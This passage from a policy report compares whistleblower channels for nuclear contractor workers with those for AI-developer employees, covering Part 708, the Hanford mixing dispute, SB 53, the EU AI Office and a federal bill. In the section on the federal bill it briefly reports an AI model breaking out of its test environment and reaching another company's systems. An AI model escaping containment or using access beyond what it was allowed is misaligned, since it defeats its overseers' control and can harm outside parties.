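A contractor's employee can take a concern to her employer's program or to the department's own employee concerns program. The department's table of reporting channels cites Order 442.1A as the basis for its own program, but Order 442.1B replaced it in 2019. The department program's staff can investigate a concern, transfer it to an office with authority over the subject, or refer it to the contractor. Referring a concern to the contractor carries the same risk as at Peach Bottom, where the NRC asked the plant's owner to investigate its own guards. An investigation by the department also involves a conflict of interest, because the local office that manages the contractor's work depends on the project's success too.

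Engineers and scientists can also file a differing professional opinion under Order 442.2 when they have a technical disagreement about safety, health or the environment that they could not settle in the normal way. Reviewers with relevant expertise examine the disagreement, and a senior department official makes the final decision. The process suits cases where engineers draw different conclusions from the same test results and nobody has hidden anything.

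### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing problem

Walter Tamosaitis raised such a concern at Hanford's waste treatment plant, which Bechtel National was building to turn the tank waste into glass for safer storage. He managed the project's research and technology for URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor.

Some of the tank waste is a slurry of liquid and heavy particles. Bechtel planned to keep the particles moving with pulse jet mixers, which draw in liquid and push it out again. If the mixers were too weak, solids could settle at the bottom of a vessel. Enough plutonium could collect there to start a nuclear chain reaction, and flammable hydrogen could build up in the settled layer. Many of the vessels were to stand in heavily shielded rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was operating, so engineers had to get the mixing right before it started.

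Bechtel wanted to close the mixing question by the end of June 2010, and part of its fee depended on meeting that deadline. On July 1 Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 technical and safety issues to a project meeting. The next day he lost his place on the project and had to leave the site. URS still employed him but moved him to a basement office and gave him little meaningful work. URS later argued that Bechtel had wanted him removed because of emails he had sent, not because of his safety concerns.

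That month Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created the Board in 1988 as an independent agency to oversee safety at the department's defence nuclear sites. The Board can send staff to the sites, hold public hearings and subpoena witnesses. It makes formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order the department to stop work.

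The Board's investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 the Board reported that managers at the department and its contractors were discouraging technical dissent, which delayed the reporting and resolution of safety problems. It also concluded that the removal of Tamosaitis had served as a warning to other employees not to question decisions. The department disputed some of these findings, but the Secretary accepted the Board's recommendations.

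The department already had the power to stop construction and people on site who knew about the mixing dispute. The Board added an investigation by people who did not own the project and a public report that the Secretary had to answer, neither of which required a licence. But the Board could act only through the department, and its report did not get Tamosaitis his job back.

For that he had to file a complaint with the Labor Department under Section 211, and he went to federal court when the department had not decided his case within a year. The trial judge ruled against him. In 2014 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived his claim against URS, ruling that a jury could find that his safety concerns had contributed to his removal and that he had a right to a jury trial. The court upheld the dismissal of his claim against the Energy Department. A separate lawsuit against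 Bechtel in state court failed.

URS laid Tamosaitis off in October 2013. In August 2015 the company, by then part of AECOM, settled the case for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided why the companies had removed him. He did much better than Vera English, but it took him five years.

The mixing question stayed open much longer than Bechtel had planned. In 2012 the department halted construction of the Pretreatment Facility, the part of the plant with the disputed vessels, and engineers spent years on further work, including tests of a full-scale vessel. The plant began making glass in October 2025 from the less radioactive part of the waste, which had bypassed that facility. The department now plans to bypass it for the most radioactive waste too. These decisions support Tamosaitis's view that the question was not ready to close in 2010, but they do not confirm every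 item on his list, because cost and other technical problems also contributed to them.

### What Part 708 protects

Tamosaitis used Section 211, but a contractor's employee who suffers retaliation can instead use the Department of Energy's own rule. The department created the rule in 1992 because the Whistleblower Protection Act covered only federal employees, while contractors ran most of its facilities and employed far more people than it did, according to its *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019).

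The current text is in the eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A worker is protected if she discloses information that she reasonably believes reveals one of the following:

- a substantial violation of a law, rule or regulation;
- a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety;
- fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds or abuse of authority.

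Part 708 protects a worker's disclosure only if she makes it to her employer, a contractor higher in the chain, an Energy Department official, a member of Congress, or another government official responsible for overseeing operations at the site, a list that does not include reporters. The rule also protects people who take part in a congressional proceeding or in another worker's Part 708 case.

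A worker can also refuse to do something that she believes would break a federal health or safety law, or that gives her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself or others. But she must first have asked her employer to fix the problem and been turned down. Within 30 days of refusing, she must also report the problem to someone on the list and give her reasons. If she doesn't take these steps, she may not be protected.

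The list of subjects extends beyond nuclear safety to wasted money and bad management, but the standard for safety concerns can be demanding. The Department of Energy's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection*, a guide for workers without a lawyer, explains that a danger is substantial only if it is likely to happen and likely to cause serious harm. Dangers that "may or may not happen" do not qualify. A missing guardrail fits that definition better than a chain reaction in a badly mixed vessel, which would be very serious but unlikely in any given year. An engineer worried about the vessel would be better protected if she could also point to a regulation that the design violated.

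One violation the guide treats as too small to count is a contractor having an employee work 16.25 hours in one day when state law allowed 16. Under the guide, breaking a company policy counts as a violation only if a law or regulation requires the policy. A worker who reports that her employer ignored a voluntary safety commitment is therefore probably not reporting a violation of law. This limit would matter a great deal in an industry whose safety commitments are mostly voluntary.

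### From complaint to decision

Part 708 covers the retaliation, not the safety problem. A worker who wants someone to examine the vessel still has to use one of the other channels. The table shows what happens to her retaliation claim.

| Step | Who acts | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| File a signed complaint | The worker | 90 days after she knew, or should have known, of the retaliation |
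| Send the employer a copy | The department office that oversees the contract | 15 days |
| Reply to the complaint | The employer | 15 days |
| Comment on the reply | The worker | 10 days |
| Forward the case, if not dismissed | The department office | 25 days after it receives the employer's reply |
| Investigate and report | An investigator from the Office of Hearings and Appeals | 60 days, with a possible 30 more |
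| Hold a hearing | An administrative judge from the same office | 90 days after the report |
| Decide the case | The administrative judge | 60 days after receiving the transcript or any later written arguments |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the first decision would come about nine months after the complaint, and an appeal could add more than three months. The department can extend its deadlines, and a worker cannot have a decision overturned on the grounds that it was late.

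Before filing, a worker must complete any grievance procedure her employer has, or wait 150 days for a result. The 90-day filing period stops running during that time. If she misses the deadline, the Energy Department can accept a late complaint for a good reason, but she would be unwise to rely on that discretion. The Labor Department rejected Vera English's complaint because it was late.

The complaint normally goes first to the head of the local office that manages the contract, or to the director of the employee concerns office at headquarters if the contract is managed from there. These officials work for the contractor's customer, and they can dismiss a complaint before anyone has investigated it. They can do so if the complaint is late, plainly without merit or outside the rule, or if the employer has formally offered an adequate remedy. The worker has 10 days to appeal.

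A case that is not dismissed goes to the Office of Hearings and Appeals, which does not manage the contractor. The office's investigator can enter the workplace, copy records and take sworn statements, and the contractor must make employees available for interviews. The investigator then leaves the case so that a different person judges the evidence. That judge can issue subpoenas, and both sides can question witnesses under oath. The office is still part of the Department of Energy, and the Secretary can reverse its decisions on appeal in extraordinary circumstances.

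The 2019 revision required an investigation before any hearing. The department explained that workers who skipped this step, usually to save time, tended to have unfocused hearings that put them at a disadvantage. The revision also allowed a judge to dismiss a case before the investigation was complete if the investigator found no real dispute about the facts and no merit in the claim. This can avoid a pointless process, but it also gives a worker without a lawyer another way to lose early. The department asked for public comment on this change and received only one comment, which was about a different subject.

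The rule is inconsistent about what a worker has to prove. Its section on burdens of proof sets the same tests as Section 211, so she needs to show only that her disclosure was a contributing factor in what the employer did. But its definition of retaliation covers only actions that the employer would not have taken "but for" the disclosure, which is harder to prove. The department's guide gives workers the harder test, so a worker who relied on it might abandon a claim that she could have won.

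If the worker wins, the judge can order the contractor to reinstate her, give her preference for a transfer, pay her lost wages and legal costs, and provide other relief that she needs. She may get her job back during an appeal, but she receives no money until it ends. If the contractor disobeys the final decision, the department may disallow some of its costs or terminate its contract. The contract thus gives the department some of the power that a licence gives the NRC, but this power is effective only if the people who manage the contract are willing to use it against their own contractor.

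### Names and secrets

A worker who files a complaint under Part 708 cannot stay anonymous, because the complaint includes her name and her employer receives a copy. A worker who asks the NRC to investigate retaliation cannot stay anonymous either. Other witnesses in a Part 708 case can ask for confidentiality. The investigator can then promise that the office will not name them to outsiders unless a law requires it or the office's director decides it is unavoidable.

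Work at weapons sites often involves classified information. A worker cannot use Part 708 if the disclosure behind her complaint improperly revealed classified or other sensitive information in violation of the law. The department does not want to reward someone for sending weapons data to a person who is not allowed to see it, but the exclusion makes no exception for a worker who is right about a serious danger and mistakenly includes details she may not disclose. "Sensitive" information also covers more than classified information. A worker would therefore need to know, before she reports a concern, which official is cleared to hear it and how to send it.

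She also has to choose between remedies, because with few exceptions she cannot pursue both a Part 708 complaint and a claim elsewhere based on the same facts. Section 211 gives her 180 days to file instead of 90 and lets her go to federal court, as Tamosaitis did. Part 708 may be more useful if her disclosure was about wasted money or mismanagement. If another body dismisses her claim because it has no jurisdiction, she can still file with the department, and the time her claim spent with that body does not count against her 90 days.

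### What the GAO found in 2016

In July 2016 the GAO published a study of how well the department protected contractors' employees. The auditors read complaint files, examined the department's evidence about whether workers felt free to speak up, and considered how the department had used its powers against contractors.

The department's evidence about openness came mainly from independent reviews and contractors' self-assessments. The independent reviewers visited sites, used sound and consistent methods, and found problems. The GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) reported that many of the self-assessments used flawed methods and made the environment look more open than it was. In some surveys only about 5% of employees responded, so the contractor could not know whether the other 95% were content, busy or afraid. Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the investigation, told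 the Center for Public Integrity that the assessments needed to be independent.

POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* quotes a contractor's employee in the study who described the environment more bluntly: "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them."

The auditors found the complaint process hard to use without a lawyer, because workers had to file motions and appeals and argue before a judge. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, described one case from the study in which the department dismissed an employee's complaint as too vague. When the employee supplied more detail, the department dismissed the complaint again for supposedly recharacterizing the events.

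The department had also made little use of its powers, issuing only two notices of violation for retaliation in 20 years. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*, the department had done little or nothing about contractors that created a chilled work environment, partly because it had never defined what counted as evidence of one or how to hold a contractor responsible. Officials had been working on stronger rules since 2008 but had not finished them.

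A small number of penalties could also mean that contractors rarely retaliated. But the independent reviews had found workers reluctant to raise concerns, which makes that explanation less convincing. The NRC had also substantiated few retaliation claims in recent years, so a separate regulator does not guarantee that workers win. However, the NRC had a definition of a chilled work environment and had written to TVA about one at Watts Bar four months before the GAO published its study.

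The department later made two changes, though neither made the contractors' self-assessments more independent. FEDweek reported that the department's lawyers had issued guidance that a contractor is not automatically entitled to have the department pay for its defence against a whistleblower, even if the contractor wins. A worker pays her own lawyer unless she wins, while a contractor that can pass its costs to the government has little reason to settle a strong claim. The department also adopted a rule clarifying that it could fine contractors for retaliating against workers who report nuclear safety concerns, according to Milano (2017).

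### The manager of a concerns program loses her job

Sandra Black ran the employee concerns program of Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the contractor that operates the department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. She lost her job in January 2015, while the GAO was working on its study. She said the company dismissed her for cooperating with the auditors, which the company denied. POGO reported that she spoke at the July 2016 press conference where Senators Markey, McCaskill and Wyden presented the auditors' findings.

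Whatever the reason for her dismissal, her position shows a weakness in any concerns program that an employer runs. The program's manager knows which complaints are valid and which managers ignored them, so she is an excellent source for an outside auditor, but those managers' superiors can dismiss her. Other workers may reasonably doubt that she can protect them if she cannot protect herself. A company could reduce the problem by requiring its board, or someone outside the company, to approve her dismissal.

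Part 708 covers participation in congressional proceedings and disclosures to members of Congress or to officials responsible for overseeing operations at a site, but it does not mention auditors by name. A worker who answers an auditor's questions has a good argument that she is covered, but she should not have to make it. The drafters of a new law could add auditors to the list.

### An expiry date for the rule

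The department wrote Part 708 and can remove it. On May 29, 2026, it published a rule that would have made all of Part 708 expire on July 13, 2027, unless officials extended it. The rule followed a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told several energy agencies to put expiry dates on their regulations.

The department had expected no controversy and planned for the change to take effect on July 13, 2026. It withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Part 708 therefore has no expiry date for now. But an identical proposal, which the department had published on the same day as the rule, was still pending in July.

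Officials argued that the department needed an expiry date to force it to review its rules, because a promise to review them would not be enough. They said the date would not decide whether any regulation survived, and they promised to ask for public comments before letting one lapse. One objector answered that the regulations would expire automatically even if the department never asked for comments or announced a decision. A protection could then disappear because officials were busy, without anyone having to argue that workers no longer needed it.

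The department left out its main nuclear safety rules, partly because doubts about their future might make it harder to hire contractors. It gave five years to a group of rules on classified information, security and personnel reliability, and one year to a group that included Part 708. Contractors would notice at once if the accident indemnity became uncertain, but they have no comparable reason to insist on protection for employees who complain.

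In 2025 the department had already removed one section of Part 708, which encouraged mediation and other informal ways of settling a complaint (Department of Energy, *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations*, 2025). Workers can still ask for mediation, so this change was minor. Losing the whole rule would be more serious, though workers would keep their rights under Section 211 and under another statute that lets contractors' employees complain to the department's inspector general. Congress passed those laws, so the department cannot end them.

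### The Hanford Concerns Council

In 1994 some Hanford contractors and whistleblowers' advocates also set up a joint council to settle disputes over safety concerns before they became lawsuits, without relying on a regulator or a court. A later version, the Hanford Concerns Council, began work in 2005. Its members included senior managers from the participating companies, whistleblowers' advocates and people with no stake in either side, under a neutral chair.

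A worker could bring the council both her safety concern and her complaint about damage to her career, which the NRC and the Labor Department handle separately. Members gathered the facts, consulted independent experts if necessary, and tried to agree on a solution. The companies agreed in advance that they would normally carry out any unanimous recommendation. Managers and advocates on the council could therefore each block a proposal, and a company could not easily ignore one that its own representative had approved.

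The two councils handled dozens of cases. Supporters credited them with avoiding expensive lawsuits and keeping experienced people at work. A technical expert who returns to her job instead of leaving with a settlement can check whether the company has fixed the problem. But the cases were confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether the solutions were good or whether other employees learned from them. The companies that joined may also have been the ones most willing to listen.

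The council had no power over companies that did not join. Bechtel did not join, so the council could not hear disputes from the waste treatment plant, where Tamosaitis worked.

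## Where employees of AI developers can report now

Employees of AI developers have fewer official channels for raising safety concerns than workers at Hanford do. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements with very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms. Anyone who refused would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have barred former employees indefinitely from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

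OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. One of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

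*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes a hypothetical case in which internal tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, can effectively help someone make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee tells the government. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most people who build these models, protects reports of violations of any law. Unless the release violated a law, the company could dismiss the employee. A nuclear worker with a comparable concern could take it to the NRC, which accepts allegations that involve no violation and can order a licensee to act without finding one.

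Some states go further than California's general statute. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and New York also protects reports of such dangers. But an employee's rights depend on the state where she works.

In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the agency, and the employees argued that OpenAI's agreements did so. They also argued that a company that breaks its public safety commitments may be misleading investors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that this second argument is weak because a company that had promised nothing could develop a dangerous model without giving its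 employees anything to report.

Wilson and colleagues also quote AI employees who answered an anonymous survey. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. Another knew of no government reporting mechanism and believed using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A third thought telling journalists anonymously might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel. These are a few selected answers, so they cannot show how common such views are.

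### California's SB 53

California closed part of the gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised that revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns.

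The new protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft also covered contractors. The nuclear cases show that safety teams aren't always the first to notice a danger. George Galatis found the fuel pool problem at Millstone while he was checking the specifications for a spare part. An AI engineer who found a danger this way might have to rely on California's general statute, and so would need to identify a violation of law.

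A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A threshold like this would exclude most of what workers at a nuclear plant report, such as a single slow valve.

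An employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which may prove more useful. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a company that skips a test its framework requires may be breaking the law. This gives legal force to commitments that would otherwise be voluntary, although each company still writes its own framework.

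The employee can take her report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticized the list as unclear about which federal agencies count, whether a member of Congress counts, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. LawAI reads "Attorney General" as California's.

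Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and response. It must also summarize reports and responses for its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, according to the legislative digest published by CalMatters. She needs reasonable cause for her belief to claim protection from retaliation.

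SB 53's monthly updates are more frequent than the NRC's status letters, which normally go out at least every 180 days. Regular reports to directors also make it harder for a manager to suppress a concern. But SB 53 does not set standards for the investigation or have anyone outside the company check it, as the NRC does when it asks a licensee to look into a concern. An AI developer could investigate poorly and still comply with the rules on the channel if it sent its updates on time.

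An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover legal fees if she wins. The burdens of proof are the same as in Section 211, the nuclear whistleblower law.

SB 53 left the penalty for violating California's whistleblower protections at $10,000, while the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for other violations of the act, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A $10,000 penalty is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

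SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate an employee's report or provide engineers to assess it. LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if the company has not broken a law. Companies send their own reports of safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make them change anything. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could therefore be fully protected from retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law, while nobody is responsible for checking whether she is right.

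The public will learn little about individual reports, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists as exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes employees' reports, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The NRC counts reports by site, which is how it noticed the sudden rise at Saint Lucie. A combined total for all developers could not reveal a similar rise at one company. But there are so few large developers, and their safety teams are so small, that separate figures might help a company work out who had reported it.

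### The European Union

In the European Union, employees can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that also supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the act. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as the world's first specialized AI whistleblowing channel. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who co-wrote the paper, advised the AI Office on the tool.

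People can use the tool to report anonymously in any official EU language. It includes a secure inbox through which AI Office staff can ask questions and report progress. The NRC gives anonymous callers a code number or phrase for the same purpose, but they have to call back to use it.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may go to the authorities without telling the company first. If a company dismisses someone who reported a breach, it must prove it had a justified reason. In some circumstances, the directive also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed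 to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

This protection works through each member country's employment law. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to use French or Irish law to contest her dismissal in California. Many of the people who train the most capable models work in the United States, so some of them may be able to report to the AI Office without having this protection.

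Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

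Providers do not need a licence from the Commission to release a model, so the Commission cannot withhold permission as the NRC did at Millstone. But it can take away a company's access to a large market, and an employee's report could give it a reason to open an evaluation. The AI Act also narrows the gap that the right-to-warn letter identified, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause harm on a large scale. A company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law even if no rule mentions the specific danger.

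Of the current recipients, the AI Office is the closest to the NRC in expertise and power. It employs technical specialists, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to risks. The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model after a report but does not require it to, and has no equivalent of the NRC's rule that a review board should normally meet within 30 days. The Commission's enforcement powers are also too new for employees to know how it will use them.

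### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced a federal bill for AI employees. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S.1792, has a companion in the House of Representatives, H.R.3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

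- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately when AI creates a "substantial and specific danger", whether to national security or to the public's health or safety;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology.

An employee would be protected even if she were wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. She could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem.

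The federal bill's danger test is much broader than California's. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen the break-in might have struggled to show, as California's law requires, that it could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would have needed to show only a reasonable belief in a specific and substantial danger that the company was not properly addressing. Bullock and Arnold caution that the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. This could exclude some signers of the right-to-warn letter, if they feared what later models might do.

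Under the bill, an employee who faced retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department, as a nuclear worker does under Section 211. The procedure and burdens of proof come from the law that protects aviation workers. If she won, she would get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, plus compensation and legal costs. No contract could waive her rights or require her to go through arbitration before seeking relief under the bill.

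The aviation procedure can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing. The AI bill would let an employee go to federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days, half the time a nuclear worker must wait.

The filing deadline is less clear. The bill gives employees six years from the retaliation, or three from when they learn the relevant facts, to file a lawsuit. Gitau and colleagues praise these limits, but an employee must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the bill states no deadline for that complaint. Aviation workers have 90 days to file theirs. If the bill adopts that deadline along with the rest of the aviation procedure, an employee who relied on the six-year limit could file too late and lose her case, as Vera English did.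 Congress could resolve this by adding a deadline for the first complaint to the bill.

The bill would not create an office to receive reports or require anyone to investigate them. Section 211 protects workers who take safety concerns to an agency with inspectors and engineers. An employee of an AI developer would have similar protection from retaliation, but would have to find an official who understood the report and had the authority to act on it.

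### Objections and trade secrets

The bill has met little open opposition. As of mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold knew of no substantial resistance from industry. They attributed this to the low burden on companies, which would only have to refrain from retaliating. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it.

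A common objection to whistleblower laws is that employees might use them to pass trade secrets to competitors. LawAI takes this seriously because a company could poach an employee to learn a rival's methods, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues think the fear may be overblown. A test result that shows a serious danger is not necessarily a trade secret, and an employee who needs to disclose a trade secret can give it to the government in confidence.

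Federal law already gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, which does not clearly close this gap. If an employee hands over confidential test data about a danger that breaks no law, her employer could argue that the immunity does not apply and that her disclosure was therefore unlawful. Wilson and colleagues recommend that a law for AI employees explicitly let them share trade secrets with oversight bodies. Such a clause would matter most for reports of dangers that break no law, which are the reports Congress would be creating the danger test to protect.

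### Where the bill stands

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to speed up his own bill by asking for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

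Congress could also override California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the bill, said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Employees in California therefore cannot be sure how long SB 53 will apply in its present form.

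Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. This could make Congress a more useful place to report concerns, since committees can demand documents and question executives, though they cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

No federal agency can do that through a licence either. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and explicitly did not authorize licensing or permits. A House bill from November would require the National Security Agency to review certain models before release, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying those models. If the bill passed, an employee's warning could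 affect a decision the company was waiting for, as a worker's allegation can affect a pending nuclear licence.

### Proposed amendments

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of frontier developers, wants Congress to pass a stronger version of the federal bill. It published its proposed amendments in July 2026 with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. Several of the amendments would give AI employees something nuclear workers already have.

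| Gap in the bill | Proposed amendment | Position of nuclear workers |
|---|---|---|
| It does not protect someone who refuses an unlawful order | Protect anyone who reasonably believes an order is unlawful and refuses it | Section 211 protects a refusal if the worker has told her employer why the practice is illegal |
| A company can still ask employees to sign agreements that it could not enforce | Forbid agreements that discourage reporting | The NRC forbids agreements that discourage workers from giving it safety information |
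| The government cannot fine a company for retaliating | Allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue | The NRC can fine the company and bar individual managers from the industry |
| It does not protect people who go public | Protect them if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious | Talking to reporters is not on the NRC's list of protected activities |

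Gitau and colleagues mainly criticize the bill's wording for requiring an employee to show a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger as well as the danger itself. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any measure, however superficial, and argue that the employee was not protected. In the Peach Bottom case, Exelon could have cited its supervisors' rounds and random radio checks, which failed to expose the sleeping guards. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees does. They would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws, because states have been passing such laws faster than Congress.

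The amendments would extend protection to people with access to a non-public model under a written agreement. Researchers at outside organizations do some of the most important tests, and they may discover that a developer has published only its favourable results. The bill covers people paid by an employer, so it may not protect these researchers from the developer whose model they are testing. Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned about unpaid testers, whose access a developer can revoke.

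Two more proposals cover unvested equity and visa sponsorship. According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, engineers at Anthropic, another frontier developer, earn a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The bill would double an employee's lost pay, but courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts. The first proposal would explicitly include it. Many employees also depend on their employer to sponsor their visas. The second proposal would treat withdrawing sponsorship because of a report as retaliation, and would let the employee stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint was pending.

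Gitau and colleagues also want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would have helped Vera English, whom GE removed from her laboratory three weeks after she handed over her list. It could also help an employee who expected to lose her job for poor work and filed a report first.

Disputes over motive are as hard to resolve in AI as in the nuclear industry. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A presumption of retaliation would oblige the company to produce its evidence, though it would not show which account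 was true.

### Proposals for an independent recipient

An employee who distrusts her company and doubts that the government will understand her report might want to speak to an ombudsperson, an independent official who receives complaints and can look into them. The right-to-warn letter similarly asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". The letter did not specify who would choose this organization, what documents it could see or what it could do if a company ignored it.

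In 2025, LawAI proposed that Congress create a hotline or designate an office to receive, process and perhaps respond to reports about AI risks. LawAI preferred an agency experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security, and suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting reports from frontier developers. If the law protected only reports to that office, employees would know where to go and companies would have less reason to worry about trade secrets, but an employee whose report the office mishandled would have no other protected channel. Section 211 gives nuclear workers an alternative because it also protects testimony to Congress.

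AIWI already runs a more limited service, called Third Opinion. An employee who is unsure whether something is dangerous can anonymously ask independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together. She is supposed to ask without revealing confidential information. The answers may help her decide whether to report, and the service needs no new law. But the experts have no right to question the company's staff or examine the model, and without seeing the company's test results they can say only whether her concern is plausible.

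A stronger recipient of reports could have a contract with the AI company on terms like those of Millstone's overseer, including access to case files. The contract could also let the recipient inform the board and a named government office. It would need to specify in advance which confidential information the recipient could pass on, because employees cannot judge the risk of reporting a concern if they do not know who will hear about it.

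### What developers promise

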